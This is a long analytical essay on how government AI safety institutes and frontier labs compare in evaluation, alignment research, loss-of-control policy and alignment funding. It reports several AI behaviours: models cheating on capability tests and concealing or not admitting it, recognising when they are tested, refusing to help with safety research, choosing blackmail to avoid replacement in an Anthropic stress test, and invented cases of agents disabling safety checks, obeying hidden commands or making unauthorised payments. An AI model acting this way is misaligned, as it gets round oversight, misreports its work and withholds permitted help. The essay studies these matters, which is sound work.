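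UK AISI looked for cheating in tests where a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. It used another AI model to check the records for cheating, and tested that monitor against examples found by people. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, which would mean GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in about 67. UK AISI thinks the monitor probably missed some cases.

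The US centre had studied the same problem eight months earlier and published much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman searched the centre's old test records and found that models had succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the records for one public cyber benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the version of the programming benchmark that the centre uses, models succeeded by looking up the solution in 0.1% of records and by disabling the checks on their code in 0.2%. On one of the centre's own cyber benchmarks, models succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of records.

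These figures don't conflict with the British ones. Hamin and Edelman counted cases in which cheating produced a success, while UK AISI counted attempts, including failed ones. The models and tasks also differed. Still, comparing the two governments' published "cheating rates" could easily mislead a reader, which is a good argument for the network's work on common definitions.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with a run when they know the model cheated. METR (2026) faced this choice in June, when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, so it isn't comparable with UK AISI's 80% figures. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

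| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first row follows METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success rewards the model for finding a flaw in the test. Excluding those runs, which seems like a fair compromise, left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

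METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research skills. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. When an outside test fails, the evaluator may therefore have to rely on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

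UK AISI deals with the problem by having people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability score. This works for now, but it is slow, and labs give outside testers little time before a release.

### Why the labs take part

Labs and governments clearly share methods, some tests and some technical problems, but it is less clear that they share a priority. Judging whether they do requires knowing what the labs get from the arrangement.

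The US centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. Agreements with three more companies in May 2026 again covered testing and research, but NIST said their purposes now included a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", which a lab's safety researchers do not obviously need.

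Compliance explains little of this in the United States and Britain, where testing remained voluntary. It may explain more in Europe. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so a company that follows the code has a reason to care about measurement even if its researchers don't find it interesting.

Government testers' work with OpenAI went well beyond what a company would need for publicity. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how British testers examined its safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, and models with some protections removed. The testers met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Publicity does play some part in such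 cooperation. Anthropic's earlier *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint American and British tests alongside the company's dedication to "transparency and responsible development".

American testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This account comes from OpenAI, which can choose which findings to disclose, but the US and UK governments broadly support it. NIST says the US centre's work led to concrete security improvements. UK AISI says it aimed to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

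Commercial interest is a better alternative explanation for the collaboration than publicity, since a company that only wanted publicity could have arranged one easy test. A flaw in ChatGPT Agent is bad for business, and government testers offer skills that OpenAI would otherwise have to buy. OpenAI mentions increased adoption of AI among the results of the collaboration.

OpenAI also has a political reason to support government testing. It wants a single national regime in which the federal government, through a stronger US centre, leads the evaluation of the most advanced systems. OpenAI argues that no US state has the expertise and access to do this fully. That is plausible, but a company would also find one national tester easier to deal with than differing state rules.

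A lab with these motives could collaborate sincerely and enthusiastically without giving evaluation a larger share of its own research. Safety evaluations made up only 11% of the labs' papers in the 2024 count.

The gap may have narrowed anyway, because UK AISI started with mostly evaluation work and then hired teams for alignment, control and safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluation fell from 80% to 60% of UK AISI's effort while it stayed at 11% of the labs'. The gap would shrink from 69 percentage points to 49. This would count as convergence, but it would result from the government giving evaluation a smaller share of its work, not from the joint tests and shared software or from the labs deciding that evaluation mattered more.

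### Whether the agreement extends to alignment

Cheating makes capability harder to measure, and it is also evidence about alignment, because the model did something its instructions ruled out. UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suggests that how a developer trains its model has a substantial effect. When asked afterwards about their cheating, models often failed to report it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

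The two governments have approached this behaviour differently. Hamin and Edelman treat it mainly as a threat to the accuracy of the tests people use to decide whether to adopt a model. UK AISI shares that concern, but it also asks whether people can trust a model to do what they intend. That is a question for alignment evaluation, where UK AISI has gone much further than the US centre, at least in public.

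Neither of the joint tests in 2024 had a section on alignment. By November 2025, UK AISI was testing whether a model would sabotage safety research if a lab used it as a research assistant. It wanted to learn about a danger inside the labs, which already use AI for some of their research. A model that quietly weakened safety research could make later models less safe, and the lab might not notice. UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

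Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they found no confirmed sabotage by these three models or by a fourth. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researchers know about it, but it is still a problem for a lab that relies on AI to speed up its safety work.

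UK AISI expanded the tests in April 2026, again with Anthropic's cooperation. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues examined four more Claude models, including early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. They tested whether a model would sabotage research unprompted and whether it would continue sabotage already under way. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

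Anthropic was willing to let UK AISI test unreleased models for signs of misalignment, which is good evidence that the two share an interest in alignment evaluation. Anthropic had less commercial reason to allow this than to have its safeguards tested. UK AISI had not listed such tests among its priorities in October 2024, so its own work changed too.

Governments and labs show much less sign of general agreement. NAAIMES excludes tests of how models tend to behave from its guidance, though the network may cover them later. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that its report on capability assessments does not cover how to determine whether a model is aligned. The shared guidance on both sides is therefore about capabilities. This may just mean that alignment evaluation is too new for common standards.

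Researchers also disagree about what a good alignment test looks like. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a dispute that began when UK AISI researchers criticised the rigour of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of the disputed studies, from Anthropic, placed models in invented situations where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, said the team removed other options until the harmful act was the model's best way to reach its goal. But he denied that the team had told the model to misbehave, since it could always accept being replaced.

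Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the team had made clear that this was a stress test. An artificial scenario can show that a model is capable of choosing blackmail, which is worth knowing before anyone gives it access to real email, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use. Such disagreements are normal in a young science, and this one arose only because people in government and at a lab were studying the same question. But it shows that they have not settled what an alignment evaluation should measure or how far its results generalise.

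METR focused on capability in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol because it thought current models were limited more by what they could do than by good intentions. It saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI told it about other incidents. METR found it partly reassuring that people were catching this behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

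METR believes that nobody can rule this out by testing a finished model before release, and that evaluators would need deep access to the lab's internal systems. In 2026, the US and British institutes were negotiating for much less access than that. It was not even certain that British testers would see every new model in time.

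## Loss of control in government and intergovernmental documents

The guidance that governments and labs share covers what models can do but barely addresses whether they do what people intend. Other official documents may also show agreement on the second problem. British officials named loss of control as a risk in 2023. By October 2026, American security agencies had published guidance on it and British ministers were putting it into a bill. These steps suggest that governments had taken up one of the labs' research problems, but they don't prove it.

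That conclusion depends on how far the documents go. A document may only mention loss of control, or it may tell a company or an agency to manage the risk. A government may also fund research on it. Only funding is good evidence of a research priority, and a government can take the first two steps without it.

### The international reports

Loss of control appeared in British official documents before UK AISI existed. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which the UK government published a week before the Bletchley Park summit, lists misuse, loss of control and societal harms among the risks that the summit would discuss. It also describes nine practices for labs. These include research on AI's risks, for which officials thought labs had "a particular responsibility and capability", and preparing to pause a model's development if it crosses a risk threshold before the agreed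 protections are in place.

This already counted as the second step, but only barely, because the officials told readers not to treat the document as government policy. The date matters because convergence requires a change between 2024 and 2026, and the same phrase was not new when it appeared in later British documents.

The summit led to a series of international reports chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out in May 2024. Its 75 contributors included a panel of advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report described loss of control as a possible future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, even once it is clear they are causing harm. It found broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of this, but disagreement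 about the future. Some experts found such scenarios implausible, some found them likely, and others thought them improbable but severe enough to deserve attention.

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, had nearly a hundred contributors. It defined loss of control more strictly, as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It separated active loss of control, in which a system works to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI and stop checking them. It also reported early growth in the abilities a system would need to undermine oversight.

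The second full report, from February 2026, defined loss of control in much the same way. The experts still judged that current systems could not cause loss of control in this sense, but they noted that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. They also dropped the separate section on bias, which the two earlier reports had listed beside loss of control as another way AI can malfunction. British ministers and the labs had moved away from bias in much the same way.

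In all three reports, the experts had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. A government that nominated an adviser could comment on drafts, but it did not promise to act on the findings.

The United States declined to back the 2026 report, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. It had backed the January 2025 report, but that support came almost entirely from the previous administration, since the report appeared nine days after Donald Trump took office. The refusal is only weak evidence that the new administration rejected the idea of loss of control. The administration may have objected more to an international process than to the science, and three of its own agencies published guidance on the subject eight months later.

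### Singapore, Brussels and Washington

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, from May 2025, is the document most directly about research. It came out of a conference supported by Singapore's government, where researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI met academics and staff of several government institutes. They sorted safety research into three areas:

- *development*, which means building trustworthy AI systems;
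- *assessment*, which means measuring their risks, including the risk of loss of control;
- *control*, which means monitoring systems after release and stepping in when something goes wrong.

"Control" here is much broader than AI control because it includes watching for misuse as well as guarding against misaligned models. The participants also argued that rival companies and countries could share some safety research because it gives no one much competitive advantage.

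The list of priorities does not prove convergence, even though people from both sides agreed to it. They took part as experts, and no government committed money to the list or agreed to reorder its own research. The list is also so broad that nearly any safety researcher could find their work on it. An institute that did only evaluation and a lab that did only alignment could both endorse it without changing their research.

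The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force because the European Commission and the member states approved it as an adequate way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from more than a thousand participants. It names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

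Signing the code is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed, and a company that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties some other way. The code reaches the second step but not the third, because it puts the work on companies and provides no public money for research. Its main effect on research priorities might therefore be inside the labs, which now have a legal reason to test for loss of control even if their executives would rather have staff work on something else.

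These documents agree partly because the same people worked on them. Bengio chaired the international reports, helped plan the Singapore conference and led one of the groups that drafted the European code. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a wide official consensus than it would be if separate groups of officials had written them.

He had no such role in the American AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan's section on investing in interpretability, control and robustness says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, lead a programme on all three subjects with the US centre and the National Science Foundation. It also recommends giving the subjects priority in the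 government's next research strategy and proposes an event at which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

The White House plan's call for interpretability and control research is closer in topic to the labs' work than anything in the US centre's list of duties. Interpretability made up about a quarter of the labs' papers in the 2024 count, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind were just starting to work on control. But the White House gave a different reason for the research. It argued that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or wherever else lives are at stake, so understanding them better would let the government use AI more. The plan does not present AI systems escaping human control as a danger in its own right.

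If a lab and an army both paid for the same experiment, that would count as convergence even if their reasons differed. The White House plan, however, recommends a research programme without funding one. It is also unusual in recommending the research without first naming the risk.

### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance that does name the risk. The NSA lists the guidance among its cybersecurity advisories. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies wrote it for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. These organisations are mostly frontier labs.

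In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break limits set by its operator. According to the National Law Review, these limits can be implicit, so an action may count as an incident even if the operator never thought to forbid it. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident but didn't.

The word "uninstructed" in this definition excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. Suppose the agent that maintains a power grid's computers reads a fault report in which an attacker has hidden a command, and obeys it. The operator did not want this, but the attacker instructed the agent, so the cause is an attack. If the agent instead switches off a safety check because that is the quickest way to finish the job, it does so without instruction from an attacker.

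Attacks and control incidents need different responses. After an attack, investigators look for the outsider and how they got in, whereas after a control incident they have to explain why the agent departed from its task, and they may find the same tendency in every other copy of the model.

A control incident comes from an AI system and a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, so one event can be both.

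| Invented case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hides a command in a fault report, and the agent shuts down a server | No, because an adversary instructed it | Yes |
| The agent breaks into a supplier's computer to get a missing file | Yes | Yes |
| The agent pays a contractor without permission | Yes | Probably not |
| The agent starts an unauthorised payment, and a bank clerk happens to stop it | Probably a near-miss | Probably not |

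The third case is close to one of the agencies' examples. The agencies also mention agents that operate physical machinery in unauthorised ways or contact outsiders without permission. A definition limited to hacking would have excluded these actions.

The choice of "uninstructed" seems deliberate. In its earlier road map for incident guidance, NIST had promised a document on agents that take "unintended" actions outside their task, according to MeriTalk. "Unintended" would have covered both attacks and failures of the agent itself, because an operator doesn't intend its agent to obey an attacker either, whereas "uninstructed" separates the two.

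It still leaves hard cases. Suppose testers tell an agent to break into an imaginary company, but someone mistakenly leaves the test computer connected to the internet, and the agent breaks into a real company with a similar name. Whether this was a control incident depends on how precisely an instruction has to specify its target, and perhaps on whether the agent had good reason to notice the mistake.

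The guidance contains ten practices in five stages:

1. *Prepare.* The operator gives an agent only the access it needs, assesses the risks, and starts work only once senior leaders accept them.
2. *Detect.* The operator defines what each agent may do, watches for departures from it, and checks that the monitoring works.
3. *Respond.* Staff shut down the activity, preserve the evidence, and check whether similar agents were involved.
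4. *Recover.* The operator restarts the agent only after verifying that the strengthened limits would have caught the incident.
5. *Report.* The operator tells affected parties, meets its legal duties, and voluntarily gives the US centre and the NSA further details.

Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has dealt with a cyberattack. More distinctively, the agencies tell operators to design their protections on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. AI control starts from a similar assumption.

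The other is what the agencies call "training-safe recovery". A lab that has an incident while training a model should recover in a way that neither reinforces the misbehaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. Repairing an ordinary server carries no such risk, because the server doesn't learn from the repair. A model might learn to stop misbehaving, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody can see, the possibility that worried METR. It isn't obvious that any lab can reliably tell these apart. This is one of the central problems of alignment research, and it appears here in an incident manual written with two security agencies.

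TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the guidance for focusing on labs. About half of the incidents that labs had disclosed since July reached an outside party, and none of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time. The executive also objects that the definition excludes attacks through hidden commands.

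The first complaint is partly right. The guidance offers victims little advice, although it tells labs to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who weren't its final target. The second complaint is less convincing. Whether an outsider instructed the agent matters to someone trying to prevent the next incident, even if it may not matter to a business that has lost data, and ordinary cybersecurity guidance already covers attacks.

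None of this amounts to the research programme in the Action Plan. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST described the guidance as progress on a different recommendation, to add AI to existing procedures for handling incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop that May, reproduces the text of that recommendation. It aims to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail, and calls for work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and responses. The guidance reaches the second step through this recommendation, and does not indicate whether the government ever funded the research on control.

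### The British plan

Britain had announced its own plan four days earlier, in a speech by its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 12 October. He promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks and from attacks that use AI, Infosecurity Magazine reports. These would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near-misses, reducing the risk to essential services, and making sure someone could properly review what went wrong. To find ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, UK AISI would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department, which by then was responsible for the bill. Narayan warned that failures and malicious use could become far more serious as AI systems gained autonomy, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

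The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, arguing that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. On her reading, if an energy company used a model, the law could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier.

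Smith wrote to oppose the clause, and much depends on the secondary legislation. But if she is right, the clause would give Britain a power that UK AISI has never had.

In May, backbench MPs had proposed a more drastic measure, an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it and that the dangers it addressed included "super-intelligent" AI that escapes human oversight. The campaign group Control AI backed the amendment, but the government did not endorse it. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. By October, then, the government had accepted that cyber law should address loss of control, at least through reporting and reviewing incidents.

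The British and American approaches both treat loss of control as a kind of incident, count near-misses, and build on cybersecurity rules. But the American guidance relies on voluntary action by labs during training and testing, whereas the British plan would use legislation and focuses more on essential services. Narayan also put loss of control and AI-powered attacks into the same set of amendments, while the American definition carefully distinguishes them.

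The lack of an agreed definition could become a problem in Britain. Neal Swaelens, head of the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and what counted as an incident. He also pointed out that companies had disclosed some incidents months late, so a duty to report would achieve little unless they could detect incidents as they happened.

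### Whether the documents mean the same thing

By late 2026 labs were also using the concept of loss of control in draft legislation. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill under which the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the three dangers that would justify this: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control. The threat would have to be imminent and involve more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

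This threshold is much higher than the American agencies'. An agent that makes one large unauthorised payment and then obeys an order to stop could have caused a control incident, but it would not trigger Anthropic's bill. It also would not count as loss of control in the international reports, because people regained control at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre seems to use "loss of control" in an everyday sense. In 2026 it advised organisations adopting agents to plan for "AI failures, misuse, and loss of control", as summarised by CyberMaterial.

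The documents use "loss of control" to mean different things, so the shared term makes them look more alike than they are. A count of official documents containing the term would group payment errors with the end of human authority over AI. The smaller incidents are still relevant to the larger one because they may reveal the same tendencies in a less capable system, and a lab can study them directly, unlike a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But an agency could become very good at handling such incidents without doing any research on how to align an AI system more capable than people.

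### From official wording to research priorities

The table lists who wrote each document and how far it went. Its third column covers weaker support as well as formal approval.

| Document | Who wrote it | Which governments supported it | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | British officials | Britain, but not as policy | Risk to manage |
| Interim international report, May 2024 | Independent experts | 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated advisers | Mention |
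| International report, January 2025 | Independent experts | 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers | Mention |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Researchers from labs, universities and institutes | Singapore supported the conference; none committed to the list | Research recommended, no money |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Independent experts | The European Commission and member states | Risk to manage |
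| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The White House | The United States | Control research recommended, no money |
| International report, February 2026 | Independent experts | More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers, but the US declined to back it | Mention |
| US guidance, October 2026 | The US centre, the NSA and CISA | The United States | Risk to manage |
| UK amendments, October 2026 | British ministers and officials | Britain | Risk to manage, if Parliament agrees |

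A sceptic could argue that much of this list reflects the views of safety researchers rather than the priorities of governments. Experts wrote the international reports, the Singapore Consensus and the European code, and many of them already cared about loss of control. A government that nominates an adviser to a report does not have to act on that report.

That criticism is fair for the international reports and the Singapore Consensus. It is weaker against the European code, because governments approved it and attached it to legal duties. It fails against the American guidance and the British amendments, which came from governments themselves. Security agencies usually write incident procedures only for dangers they consider real. Voluntary documents can also gain some force. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the American practices to become a benchmark for judging whether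 a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and they expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

However, this reply shows only that governments came to regard loss of control as a risk that somebody must manage, not that they made it a research priority. Governments manage many risks with existing knowledge, and a duty to report incidents may need inspectors and lawyers more than scientists.

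Britain is the best case for checking whether wording predicts research. Officials named loss of control in October 2023, but UK AISI didn't announce that it was hiring control and alignment teams until March 2025, and its research didn't change much in the 17 months between. The most important shift in Britain's work was therefore hard to see in its documents, which differed little between 2023 and 2025. The early wording may still have made it easier to get approval for those teams, but one country's experience isn't enough to establish that.

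In the United States, the official wording may have differed from the research in another way. A White House plan recommended work on control in July 2025, a month after the Commerce Department gave the US centre a list of duties that didn't mention loss of control. The October 2026 guidance shows that some of the centre's staff worked on the subject anyway. These documents don't show how many people did so, or whether DARPA started the programme that the plan recommended.

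The European code could bring lab and government priorities closer even if no government does more research on loss of control. UK AISI already had teams on the subject in 2025. If the code leads American labs to put a larger share of their staff on testing for loss of control, their priorities could move closer to UK AISI's. That would still be convergence, but it would result from a European rule rather than a change in British research.

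## Public and company money for alignment research

Most of the official documents on loss of control came without money for research. Britain's Alignment Project, a fund led by UK AISI, does pay outside researchers to work on alignment and AI control. Frontier labs contribute to the fund alongside governments and philanthropists, which looks like good evidence of a shared priority, though its strength depends on who chooses the projects and how much the money matters to the companies that gave it.

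UK AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15m. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists founding backers including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and others joined in February 2026, which brought the total to more than £27m.

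UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Dividing £27m by 60 gives an average of about £450,000, within a range of £50,000 to £1m. This average is rough because some of the support may be computing credits instead of cash. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5m in credits at the launch, and it isn't clear whether the £27m includes them.

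OpenAI gave £5.6m of the £27m fund, about a fifth. The announcements don't break down the rest by backer, so we can't tell how much of it is public money.

### Who chooses the projects

UK AISI selects projects in two stages. Its staff first judge whether short proposals are relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team can deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spends a few weeks improving the proposal with a UK AISI researcher. That researcher is not on the panel that assesses the final version, which should stop staff from favouring projects they helped to write. A selection board makes the funding decisions, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

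OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence this process and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. This is believable because applications closed in September 2025 and UK AISI planned to decide by November, while OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026.

The same argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, which was involved from the start. The rules in UK AISI's *How to apply* let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. There is no sign that Anthropic used this to steer money towards its own interests, but it could have had some say in which projects were funded.

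Labs also have ties to some of the fund's seven advisers, who guide its direction. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports. A third adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded a non-profit that received one of the grants. UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when assessing applications.

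UK AISI decides what the fund pays for, so OpenAI's £5.6m is better evidence of UK AISI's priorities than of what OpenAI would research with its own staff.

### From a safety case to a grant

In May 2025, before the fund existed, UK AISI's alignment team published a plan for this kind of research, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*. The team thought researchers tended to choose problems that were elegant or easy to test, and to neglect others that mattered just as much. The plan proposes a way to find the neglected problems.

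The team starts with a proposed method for aligning an AI system and sketches the safety case that a developer would have to make for it. Some steps in the argument will still lack evidence. The team then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an established field, such as theoretical computer science, and to pay specialists who don't currently work on alignment to solve it. A mathematician could then contribute without first mastering all of alignment.

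The team's main example is debate between AI systems. A developer relying on it would have to defend four claims.

| What the developer must show | Why it may be false | Fields that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the AI systems to play the debate game well | A model may not try enough different behaviours to find the best strategy | Learning theory |
| The best way to win is to give correct answers | Dishonest arguments may be too tangled to refute, and human judges may make predictable mistakes | Complexity theory, cognitive science |
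| The system will behave similarly after release | It may meet situations unlike those in training | Machine learning |
| Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety | A capable model may be able to choose when to be wrong | Learning theory, game theory |

The last claim is harder to defend than it looks, because standard learning theory treats errors as random and a misaligned model may be able to choose its mistakes. Suppose the model that maintains a power grid's computers answers one question in 10,000 wrongly. If the mistakes are random, most of them will probably be about something minor. But a misaligned model could answer 9,999 questions correctly and lie about whether it is safe to switch off a critical protection. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a guarantee based on standard learning theory would not distinguish between them.

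One funded project could help with the claim about training. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers as it learns. Researchers find it hard to predict which solution today's optimisers will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing one designed to behave according to a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training towards aligned solutions more reliably.

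A reader of the plan objected that some gaps may be nearly as large as the alignment problem itself. Almost any human mistake looks systematic if you model it in enough detail, so "systematic human error" might be too big to define first and solve afterwards. The team replied that it could make the weaker assumption that judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and design debates that report uncertainty whenever errors of that size could change the answer. This makes the problem more manageable, but the team admitted that it still requires a big assumption about people.

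The team thought there were already enough well-defined problems to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. Many of the problems can also be studied separately. If the team is right, grants are a sensible way for a small institute to support more research than its own staff could do.

### Whether the labs already do this research

The fund and the labs share some aims. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers both control and alignment, and refers applicants to lists of problems from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But researchers with the same aim can work on very different topics.

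Scientist AI is a project of LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk that it deceives people to pursue its own aims. UK AISI describes the project as safe by design, an area that accounted for only two of the labs' 80 papers in the 2024 count.

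A second project is closer to the labs' work. The economists Dirk Bergemann, at Yale, and Stephen Morris, at MIT, study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems already in use. They are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and what happens when its designers can decide what it forgets. Labs may well be interested in the answers, because they do a lot of research on training models to follow people's preferences. But their safety teams do not usually use economic theory, and none of the eleven categories in the 2024 count covers the design of institutions around AI.

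The ELLIS Institute in Germany (2026) is studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A British grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. The labs share this topic as well as the aim, because they also need to know whether a model behaves well only during tests.

Three projects out of 60 are too few to show how much of the fund goes to research that labs are already doing. UK AISI picked Scientist AI and the economics project to illustrate the range of its portfolio, so they may be more unusual than most. It has published the full list of winners, and a researcher could sort all 60 into the categories used for the labs' papers. Until someone does, I'd guess the overlap in topics is real but fairly small, because the fund was meant to recruit people from other fields.

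OpenAI also seems to favour a division of labour. It argues that labs are in a unique position to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theory and ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It specifically wants some research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. This is a good reason to pay for both kinds of work, but OpenAI does not claim that it and UK AISI have come to do the same research.

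### The second round that did not open

When the government announced the grants in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer, and the fund's website still gave that timing in March. By August the website had changed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes.

Some of the people behind the fund left to start a new non-profit, now called Resolution. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team announced it in June with researchers from the alignment group Timaeus. They plan to combine theory with experiments and use AI to speed up the research. UK AISI has not said why the fund's second round didn't open. The departures may be the reason, or staff may have been busy supervising the sixty new grants.

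Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at labs "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They are raising money for an alternative, so they have an interest in saying this. But their complaint is consistent with OpenAI's own account of what labs do best. It also suggests that some of the people who ran Britain's alignment fund did not think they had been copying the labs.

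Their new organisation will have much more money than the fund. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a guaranteed $108m and another $52m that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, $160m is about £119m, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. Transformer estimated that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, spent only about $12m on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The British fund was therefore large by the standards of alignment grants when it began, but a single philanthropic grant exceeded it about a year later.

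UK AISI's research priorities moved closer to the labs' in 2025, partly because it started an alignment team and a fund. If it doesn't replace the people who left or the grants as they run out, its priorities could diverge from the labs' again, even if the total amount of alignment research worldwide stayed the same. The effect would not be immediate, because the fund's projects can last up to two years.

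UK AISI still has an alignment team. In October 2026 it was advertising for someone to join the team and lead research on the risks of AI agents and how to reduce them. That work sounds more practical than proofs about debate, though one vacancy isn't much evidence of a change in direction.

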